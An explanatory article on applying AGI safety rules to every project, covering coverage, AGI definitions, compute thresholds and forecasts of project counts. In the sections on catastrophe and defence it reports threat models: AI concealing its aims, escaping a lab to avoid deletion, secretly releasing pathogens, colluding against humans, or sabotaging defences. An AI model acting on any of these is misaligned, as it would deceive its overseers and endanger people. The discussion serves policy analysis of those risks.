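# Applying AI safety requirements to every AGI project, present and future

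## The requirement and the terms needed to state it

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Most safety measures cover one developer at a time, as when a company tests its own model before release or publishes a policy on when it would halt training. Some researchers think this is not enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. AI Safety Fundamentals, a provider of introductory courses, describes the worry that harmful decisions by a few actors, or perhaps by one, may be enough to cause a catastrophe. This worry leads to a stronger requirement that safety rules should apply to every project able to build AGI, in every country, including projects that nobody has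 started yet, and should stay effective for as long as the danger lasts.

### Coverage and persistence

The requirement has two parts, coverage and persistence. Coverage is the share of relevant projects to which a safety requirement actually applies. Persistence means that the safety requirement stays in force and remains effective as technology, developers and governments change.

A measure can have high persistence but low coverage, or the reverse. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty projects could build AGI and that the danger lasts thirty years. If one laboratory adopts a strict policy and keeps to it for all thirty years, persistence is complete but coverage is only one project in twenty. If every government instead agrees to a moratorium (a temporary halt) that lapses after a year, coverage is complete for that year, but no project is restrained for the remaining twenty-nine. Counted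 in project-years (one project at work for one year), the laboratory's policy covers 30 out of 600 and the moratorium covers 20. Both leave at least 95 per cent of the project-years uncovered.

The words "in fact" matter in the definition of coverage because a treaty adds little if it binds a country whose laboratories no inspector ever visits. Coverage can also fall when the number of relevant projects grows. If a law names the five companies able to build AGI today and a sixth becomes able to next year, coverage drops from 100 per cent to 83 per cent, even though nobody has broken or repealed the law. Likewise, persistence can fail while a rule remains in force, if what it measures no longer tracks the danger.

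*Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Daniel Dewey, 2015) supposes that, during a "risk period", each AI project carries some risk of fast takeoff, a rapid jump in AI capability that could end in human extinction or something comparably bad. In that case, humanity's chance of survival shrinks exponentially until something ends the period. On this view, persistence means that the rules last until the risk period is over, however many years that takes.

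Writers differ on how long the requirement would be needed. AI Safety Fundamentals suggests that the worst period may be the time between somebody learning to build powerful AI and somebody learning to build it safely. Afterwards, the incentive to deploy unsafe systems may weaken, and safe AI may make the world more resilient. *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems* (2025), a post on the blog Pointers Gone Wild, argues more pessimistically that safety is not a problem to solve just once, because companies and countries will keep competing and cutting corners. Neither view has much evidence behind it, because nobody has lived through such a period. An emergency measure might be enough if AI Safety Fundamentals is right, but open-ended competition would require something more like a permanent institution.

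### Local and global solutions

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* by Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) classifies safety solutions by which AIs they affect. A local solution affects only one AI. Alignment, which means getting a system's goals to match what people want from it, is local, and so is boxing, which means confining a system so that it can act on the outside world only through narrow channels. A global solution affects any potential AI in the world, including systems that nobody has built.

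In their abstract, the three set a stricter standard, counting a solution as global only if it ensures that no AI on Earth is dangerous. The difference between the two wordings matters in practice, because a treaty that every state signs but that requires almost nothing would affect every AI and make none of them safe. Coverage measures only a rule's reach, so a rule with full coverage may still be bad.

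Turchin and colleagues' main claim is that a local solution which cannot extend to the whole world "cannot in itself determine the course of human history", because many other AIs may appear with different properties. Local solutions are still needed, since somebody has to know how to make one AI safe before a treaty can require it of all of them, and Turchin and colleagues advise considering how each solution would scale up when choosing among them. The claim also assumes that more than one project could produce AGI. If only one ever could, making that project safe would be enough.

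They see two ways for a local solution to become global. An outside mechanism, such as an international agreement, can spread it from project to project. Or the first AI that uses the solution can become the only global power, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "singleton", so that no rivals remain to apply it to. They later allow for a much softer approach, writing that helping other developers build safe AI is also a global solution if there are ways to reach all the significant ones. One of their ideas is to sell safety methods as a service, with training and customer support, on the theory that any sensible developer would pay for a tool that makes an AI pursue the goals its owner sets. They concede that the tool would work equally well for an owner with dangerous goals.

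Turchin and colleagues credit Dewey with earlier work on what they call the problem of "other AIs". Dewey had gone looking for strategies that could plausibly end the risk period, and found four classes of them:

- international coordination
- a sovereign AI, meaning a superintelligent system that acts independently on a global scale
- a project that draws its power from AI
- some other decisive technological advantage

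International coordination corresponds to the treaty route, while the rest look more like forms of dominance. Dewey also warned that many projects may be unable or unwilling to make the investments a robust solution requires. If he is right, publishing a good safety method will not be enough to get every project to adopt it.

*Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of the AI Safety Book textbook that draws on game theory, gives a different argument for looking beyond the single system. Parties that each act rationally in their own interest can together produce an outcome that none of them wants, so making each AI system reliable would still leave some of the risk in place. Turchin and colleagues worry about an unsafe AI from another project, but collective action problems would remain even if every AI worked as its developer intended.

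A solution can reach the whole world and still not last. For example, Turchin and colleagues discuss high-altitude nuclear explosions whose electromagnetic pulses would destroy unshielded electronics, an option they reject as impractical and immoral. A concerted attack of this kind could halt AI work everywhere at once, but civilisation might then recover, and the problem would probably return with it.

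### What AGI means, and why people dispute it

A rule for every AGI project needs a definition of AGI. The one above, AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, is close to Google DeepMind's. Superintelligence is higher on the same scale. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

Other definitions use different standards. OpenAI's charter compares AI with people at "economically valuable work". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) contrasts this with DeepMind's wording and calls company definitions political instruments. Surveys of experts often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* uses a much more demanding definition, under which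 AGI does essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Some researchers don't start from a list of tasks. In *Tutti aspettano l’AGI, ma nessuno sa davvero cos’è*, a round-up by the Italian daily il Giornale, François Chollet looks for the ability to learn new things about as efficiently as a person does, and Gary Marcus looks for human-like reliability.

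One problem with definitions of AGI is that they are vague. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that OpenAI's definition doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. According to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), "human-level" is no more precise, because humans differ enormously in ability, schooling and access to tools, and there is no standard set of tasks for comparing them with a machine.

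More precise wording might fix that, but people also disagree about what should count as AGI. In 2023, a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), critics largely accepted the team's account of what the model did but denied that it amounted to general intelligence. More test results could not have settled that disagreement.

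It came back on a larger scale in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither offered a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places an AI in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software around it and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautions that even a near-perfect score does not prove AGI.

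George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that, by some older definitions, AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced its arrival in 2023 because language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, thinks that today's systems still do not qualify because a truly intelligent one would learn better from far less text. Musser clarifies some of this disagreement by separating how general a system is from how capable it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

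This dispute matters for safety rules because a law that applied to "AGI" without defining it would invite every developer to argue that its own system falls short. An AGI project is easier to define than AGI itself. It is an organised effort, by a company, state, university or open group, that aims to build AI matching humans across most cognitive tasks, or is able to. Under this definition, rule-makers don't have to decide whether AGI has already arrived. The definition covers a start-up that announces its aim early, as well as a firm that denies having the aim but is assembling the staff and machines to do the job. Ability is hard to judge from outside, though, so rule-makers look for something they can count.

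### Training compute, FLOP and open weights

They most often count arithmetic operations. A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters or weights, up to hundreds of billions of them or more. Training means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the model performs well on a vast body of examples. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications. A single addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

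For language models a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about eighteen days. (FLOP per second is a speed and describes the hardware; FLOP alone is a total, as kilometres are to kilometres per hour.)

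A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. It is attractive because developers can estimate how much compute they will use before training begins, and because very large training runs need very large data centres, which are hard to hide. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and as algorithms become more efficient, developers can reach the same capability with less of it.

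An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. The training data and code of an open-weight model may stay secret, so "open-weight" implies less openness than "open-source". Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can train it further, including in ways that remove safeguards. A rule that binds only the original developer does not apply to these people, who also avoid the cost of training a model from scratch.

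### Rules for everyone, identical rules, and bans

"Safety rules for every AGI project" can sound like a call for a single worldwide rulebook, or for stopping AGI altogether. It implies neither.

A city's fire code applies to every building but is much stricter for a hospital than for a garden shed. Similarly, a universal AI rule might require a small university group only to register, but require a frontier developer, one whose models are among the most capable at the time, to admit outside inspectors. Every project would be under an effective requirement, though the requirements would differ for most of them. A requirement can also be identical for everyone it covers without covering every project, as when ten companies sign the same pledge and an eleventh does not.

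Whether a rule bans AGI projects is separate from how widely the rule applies. A single country could prohibit AGI projects on its own soil while work continued elsewhere. Conversely, Turchin and colleagues want a global solution but oppose a ban. Bans belong to only one of their four groups of solutions, "No AI". The others are a first AI that prevents rivals, a net of many AIs that keep one another in check, and arrangements in which humans form part of the AI system. They consider a "No AI" outcome unethical, because the world would forgo AI's benefits, and ineffective, because the pressure to build AI is so strong.

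Other measures can influence many developers without forbidding them to work. AI Safety Fundamentals mentions penalties for deployments that put the whole world at risk, ways for developers to assure one another that they are not taking such risks, better information about the dangers, and binding promises to share the gains, so that developers lose less by coming second in a race. It also mentions nonproliferation, which means slowing the spread of the ability to deploy overly risky AI. This is close to a ban for anyone who does not yet have that ability.

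A requirement that a project cannot satisfy works as a ban on that project, even if the text never uses the word "ban". If a rule required proof of safety before training, and nobody yet knew how to provide it, applying the rule to every project would halt AGI development until somebody found out how.

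## Whether one uncovered project is enough to cause a catastrophe

The case for covering every project rests on four premises:

1. Some AGI systems could do irreversible harm to the whole world.
2. One such system is enough.
3. Several projects will be able to build one.
4. At least one project outside the rules will take too little care.

If all four are true, rules that reach only some projects leave much of the danger in place. AI Safety Fundamentals notes that this argument holds even if AI safety isn't an extraordinarily hard technical problem. Even if any competent laboratory could build a safe AGI, one laboratory that didn't bother would still be dangerous.

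People disagree most about the claim that one unsafe system is enough to cause a catastrophe, because safe AI elsewhere might be able to contain it. The other three premises also have weak points.

### Irreversible harm, and who could cause it

No AGI has yet caused a worldwide catastrophe, and Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, accept that current thinking about how one might relies on extrapolation, analogy and thought experiments. They sketch two routes. In the slower one, an AI hides its aims while becoming deeply embedded in the economy, and perhaps in the armed forces. It gains control of factories and then strikes everywhere at once. In the faster one, a less capable AI escapes from the laboratory and attacks power grids, banks or communications to gain more freedom to act. Barten and Martin think an AI might try this even with poor odds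 if it expected its developer to delete it otherwise.

How hard it would be for one project to cause an irreversible catastrophe depends on what counts as irreversible. Killing every human with present technology looks very difficult. But an AI might be able to take control without doing that if it could credibly threaten enough of the right people. So the premise that one project is enough is plausible but unproven. It matters because if the world could recover from the worst an AGI could do, governments could let developers make mistakes and tighten the rules afterwards, as they have with most technologies.

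It is easier to believe that several projects will be able to build AGI, since AI advances have tended to spread. AI Safety Fundamentals gives the early example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. About a year after OpenAI announced it, researchers at the Chinese company Huawei released a model of comparable size, and within another six months or so roughly six developers had similarly large models. Some researchers thought the Chinese models performed much worse despite their size. However, the premise only requires the gap in performance to close before the danger has passed.

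Theft can also put a careful project's model in careless hands. Suppose a hostile state has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights from a single central AGI project. With three projects, the thieves have to divide their effort, so suppose the chance falls to 33 per cent for each. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the least secure project matters more than the average one.

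### Why somebody would take too little care

One reason to expect carelessness is that a developer who cuts corners receives the gains from being first but bears only a small part of the added risk to the world. Another is that a developer who expects a rival to cut corners may do the same, believing that its own AI would be less dangerous than the rival's.

AGI development is often compared to a race through a minefield in which one mine is big enough to endanger all the racers. Even if making a powerful system safe took only 10 per cent more effort than making a dangerous one, one of many projects might still decline to make that extra effort. If each of fifteen projects independently had a 90 per cent chance of making it, there would be only about a 21 per cent chance that all of them did.

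Some projects might also mistakenly believe that they had already made their AI safe. Making an AI safe enough to sell can be much easier than making it robustly safe. A developer can train away the bad behaviour it sees, but the same training may teach the system to hide bad behaviour until nobody can stop it. A company with good intentions and a large safety team could therefore build an unsafe AI without knowing it.

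Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that good intentions don't remove the problem. They imagine a group of agents who all want what is best for everybody, each of whom can take some action alone. Each agent estimates the action's value with a random error. If the action is in fact harmful, it still goes ahead when even one agent overestimates it badly enough. Let p be the probability that any one agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one. With N agents whose errors are independent, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

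P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five actors each independently have a 10 per cent chance of misjudging, the probability that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. That leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one misjudges.

Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of European rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released them, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did, expecting some hunting and little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

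Agents who understand the problem can correct for it by asking what they should believe if they are the most optimistic member of the group. In one version of the model, the action's true value and each agent's error both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. A lone agent should act if its estimate is above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* develops this reply and cites evidence that people behave quite rationally in various settings, but adds that agents would do far better by taking a majority vote.

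*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a different objection, which is that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour discouraging people from acting alone. I expect this objection to matter less for AGI than for most decisions, because the historical record only includes mistakes that humanity survived.

The model fits AGI only loosely. Developers compete for money and prestige, which pushes them all to go ahead, and they read the same research, so their errors aren't independent. The curse also concerns a single action about which people hold different beliefs, whereas each AGI project builds a different system. Even if every developer agreed that its own system carried a 5 per cent risk, building ten such systems would be riskier than building one.

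### The arithmetic of partial coverage

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose fifteen projects run for ten years, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of getting through all 150 project-years without one is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 78 per cent. Now suppose a safety rule cuts a project's yearly risk to 0.1 per cent for as long as the rule applies to it.

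| Projects under the rule | Duration | Chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78% |
| Five named laboratories | Ten years | 65% |
| All fifteen | First five years only | 56% |
| Fourteen of the fifteen | Ten years | 21% |
| All fifteen | Ten years | 14% |

Making five laboratories ten times safer lowers the total risk by only 13 percentage points, because the other ten projects are no safer than before. A universal rule that lapses halfway through the decade lowers the risk somewhat more, but still leaves it above 50 per cent. Applying the rule to every project for the whole decade reduces the risk to 14 per cent, which is still alarming, and only a stricter rule could reduce it further.

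The row with fourteen projects gives less support to the claim that one uncovered project is enough. A single holdout that is no riskier than the others were before the rule raises the total risk from 14 to 21 per cent. That is a real increase, but most of the rule's benefit remains. A reckless holdout, with a yearly risk of 10 per cent, raises the total to 70 per cent. Projects that would have been careful anyway give up the least by accepting a rule, so the ones that avoid it may well be riskier than average.

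The assumption of independence also matters. At the other extreme, suppose that all the projects share one flaw, so that in a bad year every project outside the rule fails together. Fifteen projects are then no more dangerous than one, and the ten-year risk is about 10 per cent instead of 78. But covering five laboratories now achieves nothing, because the remaining ten still fail in the same bad years. Only covering all fifteen helps, and it brings the risk down to about 1 per cent. So correlation makes the overall picture less frightening and makes partial coverage look worse. (A shared flaw might also have a shared fix, though, which one laboratory could find and publish.)

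A government that can reach only a few laboratories should begin with the leaders, which probably carry more of the early risk because they will reach dangerous capabilities first. Suppose the five leaders each have a yearly risk of 2.6 per cent and the other ten projects each have 0.2 per cent. With no rule, the ten-year total is 78 per cent. Cutting the risk tenfold at the five leaders brings the total down to 28 per cent, whereas the same cut at five of fifteen equally dangerous projects brings it down only to 65 per cent. The advantage of starting with the leaders shrinks as the other projects catch up.

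### Weakest links and best shots

Economists define a public good as something that benefits everyone, including those who did not contribute to it. In the standard theory, the amount available is the sum of what everybody contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount is the smallest individual contribution, so the least careful participant decides the outcome, as with a chain in which each person is responsible for one link. Under the best-shot rule, the amount is the largest individual contribution, as when many people try for a single prize and only one has to succeed.

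Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because the disease can return from the last country where it survives. Limiting climate change depends more on the sum of all countries' emissions, which a very small country hardly affects. By the arithmetic above, AGI safety is close to a weakest-link good but not strictly one. The chance of survival is the product of every project's chance of avoiding disaster, so each improvement helps a little. Under a strict weakest-link rule, making five of fifteen projects safer would not have raised the chance of survival.

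Hirshleifer concludes that people tend to contribute too little to any public good, but that the shortfall is smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and larger under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone's effort is necessary, so people can't leave the job to someone else. He uses this to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour.

Smallpox eradication suggests some limits to that optimism. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) observes that in theory free riding should not have threatened eradication. But some countries couldn't eliminate the disease without help, and raising the money was difficult even though the global benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1. Eradication succeeded anyway. AGI looks harder in at least one respect, because a country that eliminated smallpox protected its own people, while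 a developer that slows down for safety may lose its lead.

AGI safety is also partly a best-shot problem. Once one laboratory discovers a reliable way to make AI safe, others can in principle use it. If safe AI could also contain unsafe AI, one good enough project might protect everybody, and a single dangerous system would not be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### The hope that safe AI could contain unsafe AI

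People who favour merging AGI development into one project sometimes compare starting a new project to drawing a ball from an urn of safe and unsafe AIs. They think an unsafe AI would do more harm than a safe one could undo, so the world should have as few projects as possible. Their opponents answer that one responsible laboratory could make the other projects safer. It might share an alignment method that works for more powerful systems, or produce convincing experimental evidence that standard training leads to AI that seeks power. It might also show that a safe AGI can succeed commercially, which would leave other companies with fewer excuses.

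The opponents' case relies partly on competitors being willing to share alignment methods, which could mean giving away valuable secrets. It also relies on timing, because one good laboratory can change what everybody else does while AI is still weak enough for people to respond to evidence. It might not be able to once an AI can design weapons that could end the world.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a more detailed case for defence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has an ending in which a superintelligent AI secretly infects most of humanity with engineered pathogens in mid-2030 and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He thinks the second-strongest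 AI should at least be able to install air filters by 2030 if the strongest can cover the prairies with factories by then.

Buterin estimates that better ventilation, filtering and ultraviolet light might cut disease transmission by a factor of four. Tests that detect an infection within hours might cut it by a factor of three, and even a crude boost to the immune system by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18. An epidemic dies out once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and Buterin thinks a reduction of ten to twenty times would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. These are rough guesses, and an engineered pathogen could spread more easily than measles. But his argument doesn't require a perfect defence, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a reason not to attempt an attack that is likely to fail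 even partly.

He acknowledges that he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. An attacker who alone had a superhuman tool for finding bugs would find plenty, but if everyone had such tools, software developers would use them to find the bugs before release. To protect people from manipulation, he wants them to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and can analyse what they are being told.

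All of this depends on three conditions. Local authorities, rather than puppets of the leading AI, must control physical security. The leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. And it must not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to build defences. Buterin therefore accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he explained how this might happen. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, an AI twice as powerful as its rival stays twice as powerful, but if the growth rate rises over time, a small lead widens. A sudden breakthrough could then let whoever found it pull away before anyone else responded.

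### The reasons to doubt it

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a friendly AI close enough behind the leader could foil any particular attack, but he doubts that any would be that close. He thinks a six-month lead is probably too large, and he would feel better if several companies were within three months of the front. At least one of them would also need a safe AI. But he expects the extra work of making an AGI safe, which he calls an alignment tax, to set a company back by more than three months. The careful company would then be too far behind to help.

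Tom Davidson, replying in the same discussion, thinks a six-month delay is tolerable because building the physical infrastructure for a takeover could take years. He also thinks Buterin's argument should make people happier about a world where only one laboratory solves alignment, and warier of putting everything into a single AGI project.

However, having more projects might not produce a defender. Another participant, abramdemski, points out that even thousands of companies would train their AIs by similar methods on similar data, so the systems might share the same faults. Lukas Finnveden adds that if several superintelligences were all misaligned, they would probably cooperate against humanity and split the gains. GideonF suggests that one of them might instead side with humans in return for a larger share. Thane Ruthenis answers that humans could not verify or enforce such a deal.

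The AI that people rely on to invent defences could also be misaligned. It might then work hard on useless defences and neglect the ones that would stop it. Davidson proposes asking the AI for its fifty best ideas and comparing them with a list from human experts, so that suspicious omissions would stand out. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what counted as suspicious. He thinks companies already neglect measures that outsiders consider important without anyone taking this as proof of bad intent.

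Even a safe and capable defending AI may have less freedom than its attacker. Barten and Martin argue that an AI which follows its owner's instructions would have to obey the law, because its owner would be liable if it didn't. An AI run by a private security company could protect its clients' systems but might have few legal options beyond them. A police AI could act only after someone broke a law, and only within its own territory, while a military AI acting abroad might start a war. The attacking AI could ignore these limits and steal money, break into servers and copy itself anywhere. Defenders would have some advantages, including public trust, legal funding and help from the authorities. Barten and Martin don't claim to know which side would win.

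Barten and Martin also propose a "single domain theorem", which says that if attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the whole defence fails. This is close to true by definition, but it identifies a weakness in the usual advice to use many imperfect layers of protection. Three independent layers that each stop 90 per cent of attacks let through only one attack in a thousand, but they offer no such protection against an attack that bypasses all three. Barten and Martin estimate that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security, while the balance for large-scale manipulation is unclear. They call these judgements speculative, and Barten says that AI helped to write parts of the analysis, so the ratings are better treated as things to investigate than as findings.

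*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) is more pessimistic, according to a catalogue abstract. It argues that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones because attack is easier than defence, people would not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the good AGIs would lack resources. Better cybersecurity, social resilience and global coordination seem unlikely to be enough. The measures that might work are drastic, such as forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI or relying on friendly AGIs that humans could no longer correct, and the paper considers it unlikely that anyone would carry them out.

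In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd argues that once many people have AGIs that follow orders and can improve themselves, whoever attacks first probably wins. On this view, an uncovered project could be dangerous because of what its owner wants, even if its AI obeys perfectly.

### What would decide the question

Much of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Davidson is about speed, and they may be picturing different attacks. A takeover that requires new factories and robot armies gives defenders time to notice and respond, so a six-month lead might not be decisive. An attack that needs only a pathogen or a set of software flaws could be over before defenders had time to install any defences, so these would need to be in place already when a dangerous AI appears.

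Researchers can study parts of this question now. They could measure how much air filtering and rapid testing reduce transmission in real buildings, and how long a city takes to put them in place. They could also give equally capable AI systems to attackers and defenders of the same software and see who wins, then repeat the test with the defenders' systems several months behind. These tests would show whether Buterin's factor of 18 is roughly right and how quickly a lead turns into a decisive advantage, though they wouldn't settle what a superintelligence could do.

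It would be harder to establish whether any of the most capable AIs will be safe. That depends on how large the alignment tax is and on whether humans can tell a safe AI from one that is pretending to be safe. If they can't, the supposed defender might be part of the threat. Whether governments would give a defensive AI enough legal authority to act is a political choice, so no experiment can settle it in advance.

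The answers affect which projects it is safe to leave uncovered. Kokotajlo thinks that misalignment in less powerful AIs may be tolerable so long as the most powerful ones are aligned. That would allow lighter rules for projects far behind the leaders. But if a modest AI could help design a pathogen that nobody could stop, a project years behind might still be dangerous.

Buterin is confident in defence, but he still wants to slow down the development of superintelligence, and he thinks the best way to do it probably involves an international treaty on the most advanced hardware. He considers military-adjacent actors the main source of risk and expects them to push hard for an exemption, which he says the treaty must not grant.

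## How many AGI projects exist and how new ones appear

To calculate what share of relevant projects a rule covers, one must know how many exist, and there is no worldwide register. Some researchers have instead searched public sources for groups trying to build AGI, and others have counted the models trained with very large amounts of compute. The two methods give quite different results, and both can miss a project that does not disclose its work.

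### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list every active AGI project. It found 45, with a presence in 30 countries. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank he directs, Baum searched eleven earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists and the web. The three largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European academic effort to simulate the brain.

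*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the search with extra sources, chiefly Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. It counted groups that were working towards AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence and had been publicly active in the previous three years. It found 72 projects, with leaders in 23 countries and partners in 14 more. Thirty-two were based in the United States, five in China and four in the United Kingdom. More than half belonged at least partly to private companies, 15 to universities and three to governments. Thirty had roughly five full-time staff or fewer, and some of these looked like one person's hobby.

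Only 18 of the 72 projects had dedicated AGI safety efforts. Another 12 acknowledged the problem but had no such effort, four dismissed it, and Fitzgerald and colleagues could not determine the position of the other 38. Some of those 38 may have worked on safety without publishing anything about it.

The wider search also found 25 projects active in 2017 that Baum had missed, raising that year's total from 45 to at least 70. Six of them had no public presence in 2017, so nobody could have found them by searching. A regulator who treated the 2017 list as complete would have covered 64 per cent of the projects. By 2020, 12 of the original 45 had ended, several because the researcher in charge moved on or retired, and the list would have included only 33 of the 72 active projects, or 46 per cent. These percentages make the list look worse than it was, because nearly all the missing projects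 were small.

The choice of what to count was a more serious problem. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was already too big a field to survey one project at a time, so Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that did only deep learning, unless the group said it was trying to build AGI. They listed OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft, Baidu, Tencent and a project at Facebook. They examined seven other large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Alibaba, and found no AGI project at any of them. They judged that Google Brain, then separate from DeepMind, focused on narrow AI. They warned that the landscape would look substantially different if AGI could come from deep learning.

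By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, had identified 33 publicly known models with an estimated training compute of at least 10²⁵ FLOP, made by twelve developers. Three of these developers (OpenAI, Google and Meta, formerly Facebook) had projects in the 2020 survey. Four others (Anthropic, Inflection, Mistral and xAI) did not exist in 2020. The remaining five (Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, NVIDIA and Zhipu) existed but had none of the survey's 72 projects. Two of the four largest projects in 2020 were brain simulations in Lausanne, Switzerland, and neither has a model on Epoch's list.

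### Forecasts of the number of models

It is easier to count models above a compute threshold than to judge who is serious about AGI, and governments have begun to use such thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed them. Their main data are 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch's database of notable models, meaning ones that are highly cited, expensive, widely used, state of the art or historically important. The forecast has four steps:

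1. Project the total compute that the world will use for AI. Historical data suggested growth of 6.3 times a year and an outside forecast suggested 3.4. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight and arrived at about 4.1.
2. Set aside part of that total for training models that developers release. They assumed 40 per cent in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.
3. Choose the share of the year's training compute that goes to the largest single run, somewhere between 5 and 50 per cent.
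4. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 per cent of it, and models in the next tenfold band down used about a tenth as much. The simulation adds models at random to each band until the band's compute runs out.

They ran this a thousand times. The table gives the median results, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

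| Year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above a fixed threshold rises by more each year because training runs keep growing. The number whose training runs are close in size to the largest hardly changes. A regulator who set the threshold relative to the largest run would have to cover about 15 new models each year, but would stop covering new models as large as the frontier models of a few years before.

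There are far fewer developers than models. OpenAI and Google together made 14 of the 33 models on Epoch's list. The third step of the forecast gives a rough idea of how many developers could compete at the top. If the largest run takes half the year's training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it takes 5 per cent, up to twenty can. Kumar and Manning weighted their forecast towards smaller shares because they expected more newcomers to follow xAI, Inflection and Mistral.

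The totals also don't match what any one government would regulate. They include models that a developer might release only in China, where neither European nor American rules would apply. They leave out companies that modify other developers' models, though the European Union's AI Act may cover some of these companies.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90 per cent intervals. But they had used the same years to build the model, which weakens this evidence. A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), starts from the size of the largest training run instead of total compute. It predicts about 30 models (range 10 to 80) above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Both forecasts rely on the same database, so they could share its errors.

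Epoch's count of models above 10²⁵ FLOP does not yet confirm or rule out a forecast of 45 by the end of 2025. Its list of 33 ends with models from mid-2025, and it names another 22 that might be above the threshold. Many developers don't disclose their compute, and Epoch then often infers it from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, this method gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold of 10²⁵.

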